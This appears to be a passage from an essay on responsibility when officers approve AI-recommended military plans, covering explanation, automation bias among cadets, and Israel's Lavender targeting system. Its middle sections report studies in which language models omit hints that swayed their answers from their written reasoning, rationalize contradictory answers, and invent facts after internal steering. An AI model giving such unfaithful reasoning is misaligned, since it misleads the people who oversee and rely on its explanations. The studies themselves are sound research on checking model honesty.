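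International law may require some of this understanding. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that a military must be able to foresee what its weapons will do and explain afterwards what they did, and that using a weapon with fully opaque AI could therefore violate the law of armed conflict. The article covers machines that act physically, not purely digital systems that support or replace tactical decisions. Its argument applies less directly to the colonel's software, since he can examine plan A himself before he orders it.

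### The banana and the pear

A system can give a true reason for its recommendation and still leave the user unable to justify it. In an imaginary dialogue by Kozlovski, a meal-planning system recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, then guesses that the system ranks soft fruit above crunchy fruit. The system says no to both. It agrees that sweetness is a good reason to choose the pear but repeats that it chose the banana for its creaminess, and the user gives up.

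A banana's creaminess makes it an acceptable dessert, but a pear is acceptable too, so creaminess does not explain why the banana was chosen over the pear. Kozlovski points out that this matters much more when a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. A doctor who can say only that A is younger has not justified the choice if other considerations favour B. Likewise, saying that plan A was fast does not explain why the colonel preferred it.

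But if nothing ranks the banana above the pear, the system has no better reason to give. The user would have understood "both are good desserts, and I picked one at random." The system's answer is confusing because it presents a merit of the banana as if that had determined the choice, and leaves out whatever did determine it.

Software that adds up weighted scores can show how its recommendation depends on the weights. It could report that plan A leads plan B by 6.4 to 6.2 with speed weighted at 0.6, but that plan B would lead if the weight were below 0.57. The colonel could then ask who set the weight at 0.6.

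| Kind of responsibility | Question about the colonel | What he needs from the software |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Does he deserve blame for ordering plan A? | Enough information to check that A is lawful and free of plain mistakes |
| Answerability | Can he justify choosing A over B? | A comparison with B, including the trade-off that put A ahead |
| Attributability | Does the order express his values? | The trade-off, in time for him to accept or change it |

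Baum and colleagues want explanations to be short and to list the considerations for and against a recommendation, with the strength of each. Kozlovski doubts that this is always possible. If a system uses 1,000 variables and the three largest together account for 4 per cent of the score, naming those three is accurate but explains almost nothing. Exact weights can also make the moral question seem more precise than it is. He thinks such an explanation may still be good enough for accountability, because its main purpose there is to show that the system did not rely on a clearly bad reason.

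### Explanations that come after the answer

A colonel who asks why the software recommended plan A may also get an explanation that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation. Engineers sometimes explain an opaque system by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. Kozlovski reports the concern that the resulting explanation may be only a plausible story. Suppose a neural network has ranked thousands of pairs of plans, and a formula with speed weighted at 0.6 reproduces 95 per cent of its rankings. The network may have learned to imitate past commanders, who happened to like fast plans. The formula would then predict the network's rankings well but give the wrong reason for them. The 5 per cent it gets wrong would probably include many pairs with nearly equal scores, and under-determined choices are often between such pairs.

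Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that this order does not prove the reasoning caused the answer, since the answer may have been fixed before the reasoning was written. Such post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what led to the answer.

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the hint appears in the written reasoning. When Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, the hints that had changed the models' answers appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and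 in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among hints that influenced a model's answer, the share acknowledged in its reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. A colonel gives this kind of hint when he tells planning software which plan he likes. If the software then recommends that plan, its stated reasoning may include speed and surprise but not his preference.

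Officers are also likely to read only the final answer, because the reasoning before it can be very long. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 11.8 per cent, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of the cases. An army could show officers the reasoning as well, but an officer with 30 recommendations to review in an hour would not have time to read it all.

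These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young notes that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about somebody's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. It also argues that the explanations themselves are doubtful, because a model produces them in the same way as its other text, with no access to information about how it reached its answer. It adds that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. An army that added a request for reasons to its planning software would therefore have to check whether the recommendations had changed.

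Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used the internal activity of five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, recorded just before each model started to write its reasoning, to predict its eventual answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored at least 0.993 on questions about whether some social behaviour was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where most of the models benefited from working through the steps. They then altered the internal activity to push the models towards the opposite answer. The models often changed their answers, and sometimes made up facts to support the new ones, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

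The result is worrying because questions about acceptable behaviour are the closest of these tasks to a commander's moral choices. But the questions were fairly easy. The models answered 79 to 90 per cent of them correctly without writing any reasoning, so it is not surprising that they had an answer before they started to reason in writing. Cox and colleagues also tried to push a reasoning model towards different answers and rarely succeeded. The larger systems that armies use may also behave differently.

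A model's explanations may be least reliable when a choice is open. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model's initial leaning was weak. A model would probably lean only weakly when two plans are both good, although a model with a hidden preference for speed could lean strongly towards plan A.

A colonel can check a model's arguments himself by asking in one conversation whether plan A is better than plan B, and in another whether B is better than A. If the model answers yes to both, at least one of its arguments is unsound. If the choice is under-determined, the right answer to both questions is no. A yes and a no would show only that the model has a consistent preference, which might come from a hidden weight. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a similar test in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning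 in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asking models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave coherent arguments for answering yes to both. Rates of this kind of rationalization were as high as 13 per cent in commercial models, but only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

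A misleading explanation does less harm if the officer checks the recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how well future officers do this in an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They gave the cadets a task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, and compared the cadets with the 702 adults from that study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The earlier study, published in 2024, found that automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

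Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, and they also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

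In the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures understate automation bias, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they counted only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was well tested, but about as often for an AI as for a human analyst. That seems sensible, since how well a source has been tested is a better guide to its accuracy than whether it is a machine.

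The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 per cent of the time and the public 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds. If the advice was correct in about half of those rounds, the cadets must have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

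The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the public had good reason to follow advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Wrong answers also had no lethal consequences.

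The experiment's main limitation as evidence about open choices is that every aircraft had a correct identification. A cadet could reject bad advice by pointing to the aircraft's tail, but an officer comparing two acceptable plans has no such evidence that one is correct. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer using ranking software often sees the ranking first. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much such software influences officers.

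### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case in which critics say human approval became a formality. Wood and colleagues describe it as essentially a database of people. It gives each person a risk score based on patterns such as phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Wood and colleagues note that public information about the system comes mainly from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts.

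The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the most influential report in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. His sources said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that speed, one person could approve strikes on 180 people in an hour, about 18 of them misidentified as fighters, and checking that each target was a man would catch few of these errors.

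The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Israel has also said that a person must approve every strike, and has compared its targeting software to a glorified Excel sheet. Wood and colleagues report this reply in connection with Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets.

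Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds for each review were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. But commanders could have both accepted a high error rate and left analysts little time to find the errors. Records of how long each review took and how many targets analysts rejected would help settle the matter, but the public has not seen them.

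Whether a particular man is a fighter is a question of fact, but choosing the score at which a person becomes a candidate for attack is a more under-determined decision. Suppose a high threshold produces a list of 1,000 people with 50 mistakes, and a lower one produces a list of 3,000 with 450 mistakes. The longer list contains more fighters but needs far more checking. Several thresholds might be defensible if analysts then verified every name, but few would be otherwise. The commander who sets the threshold should be able to answer for it, while an analyst who receives the list can answer only for how carefully he checked the names.

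### Whether approval makes the decision the officer's own

Armies commonly assume that an officer who approves a recommendation has made the decision. Commanders have always adopted plans that their staffs wrote, and people regard a general who signs such a plan as having chosen it, because he could have rejected it or asked for another. If software is only a tool, the same is true of an officer who approves its recommendation.

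Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that such systems are more than tools, because they shape how their users see a situation and what they think they can do about it. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help tank crews find targets faster, which gives the operator a list of "objects of interest". The army compares it to an extra soldier in the tank and stresses that it cannot fire. Schwarz replies that a person who has seconds to choose from a machine's list has a diminished role, even though he pulls the trigger.

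Schwarz's point is strongest when applied to what the list leaves out, because a gunner who sees three objects will probably not consider a fourth. Human staffs also leave things out, but a commander can ask them what they omitted and why. Software may be unable to provide a reason, or may produce a fabricated one. Schwarz's argument shows how approval can lose its value, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

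Some critics go further and say that approval merely supplies someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. People could have held the engineers, the company, the legislators or the safety driver responsible, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticized Uber for not supervising its drivers properly, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. The tracing condition would have required Uber to give her a job she could realistically do.

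In the West Point results, cadets resisted wrong advice in roughly nine rounds out of ten, which suggests that approval can sometimes do more than this. It can prevent mistakes when people have the time and information to find them. An army could test how well an officer's review does so by planting known errors. Suppose he reviews 100 recommended targets, including ten protected buildings added by the testers. If he rejects nine of the ten and few of the others, his review is worth having. If he rejects only one of the ten, his approval is mostly a formality, and blaming him for the next mistake would be unfair unless he had the means to do better.

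Rejecting a machine's advice is not valuable in itself. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment.

### When both options are good

Planted errors can't test an officer's independence in an under-determined decision, because neither option is an error. Suppose the software recommends plan A because it weights speed at 0.6, while the colonel would have weighted speed at 0.5 and preferred plan B. He accepts that 0.6 is also reasonable, so he can't say the software is wrong. To order plan B, he would have to insist on his own weight, and he has no argument that 0.5 is better.

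Kozlovski suggests that people in this position may be too perplexed to contest the recommendation, and so lose some of their agency and their sense that the decision is theirs. The colonel also has a selfish reason to accept it. If he overrides the software and plan B goes badly, he will have to explain why to an inquiry, whereas if he accepts plan A and it goes badly, he can point to the software's recommendation.

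Over a campaign, this reluctance could have a large effect. Suppose the commanders at 100 towns would, on their own, split evenly between plan A and plan B, but the software always recommends plan A. If only one in five of the commanders who prefer plan B overrides it, 90 towns will get plan A. Each order is defensible on its own, but the software's weighting has in effect become the army's policy.

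The colonel is still accountable for approving plan A if he could check that it was lawful and free of obvious mistakes. He can also be answerable for it if he knows about the 0.6 weight. He can honestly say that both plans were acceptable, that the army had set this weight, and that he saw no reason to depart from it. Whoever set the weight would have to answer for it.

Attributability is harder to establish. The colonel might reply that he thought about plan A, committed himself to a quick end to the fighting and adopted the recommendation as his own. On Ruth Chang's account of commitment, this could be true even though the software suggested the plan. But if he would have committed himself just as sincerely to protecting civilians had the software recommended plan B, the software's recommendation determined which value he stood for.

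An experiment could show how often this happens. Researchers would give officers two plans that independent judges consider acceptable, and randomly recommend plan A to some officers, plan B to others and neither to the rest. Suppose half the officers choose plan A without a recommendation, 80 per cent choose it when the software recommends it, and 20 per cent choose it when the software recommends plan B. The recommendation would then have determined the choice for about 60 per cent of officers, assuming nobody deliberately goes against it. If those officers justified their choices by citing speed or safety and never mentioned the software, they would be rationalizing choices that the recommendation had determined.

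Officers could keep more control over the decision by choosing before they see the recommendation, as the cadets did. The colonel would write down plan B and his reason, and the software would then warn him if he had overlooked a minefield or a hospital. If he changed to plan A, the record would show that he had first chosen plan B. An analyst with hundreds of names to review would not have time to do this.

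Designers could also have a language model estimate only how fast and how safe each plan is, and use a published formula to combine those scores into a ranking. The explanation of the ranking would then be correct by design. Young describes a similar method, in which a model translates a question into computer code before solving it, but notes that this does not work for open-ended reasoning. A model might also skew its estimates towards the plan it would have recommended anyway, as a staff can when it knows what the colonel wants. And a formula would be little help to the officer facing the mutiny, since nobody has a credible way to score deterrence against reconciliation. He would do better to ask the software for the best case for each response, and to make up his mind before asking which one it recommends.
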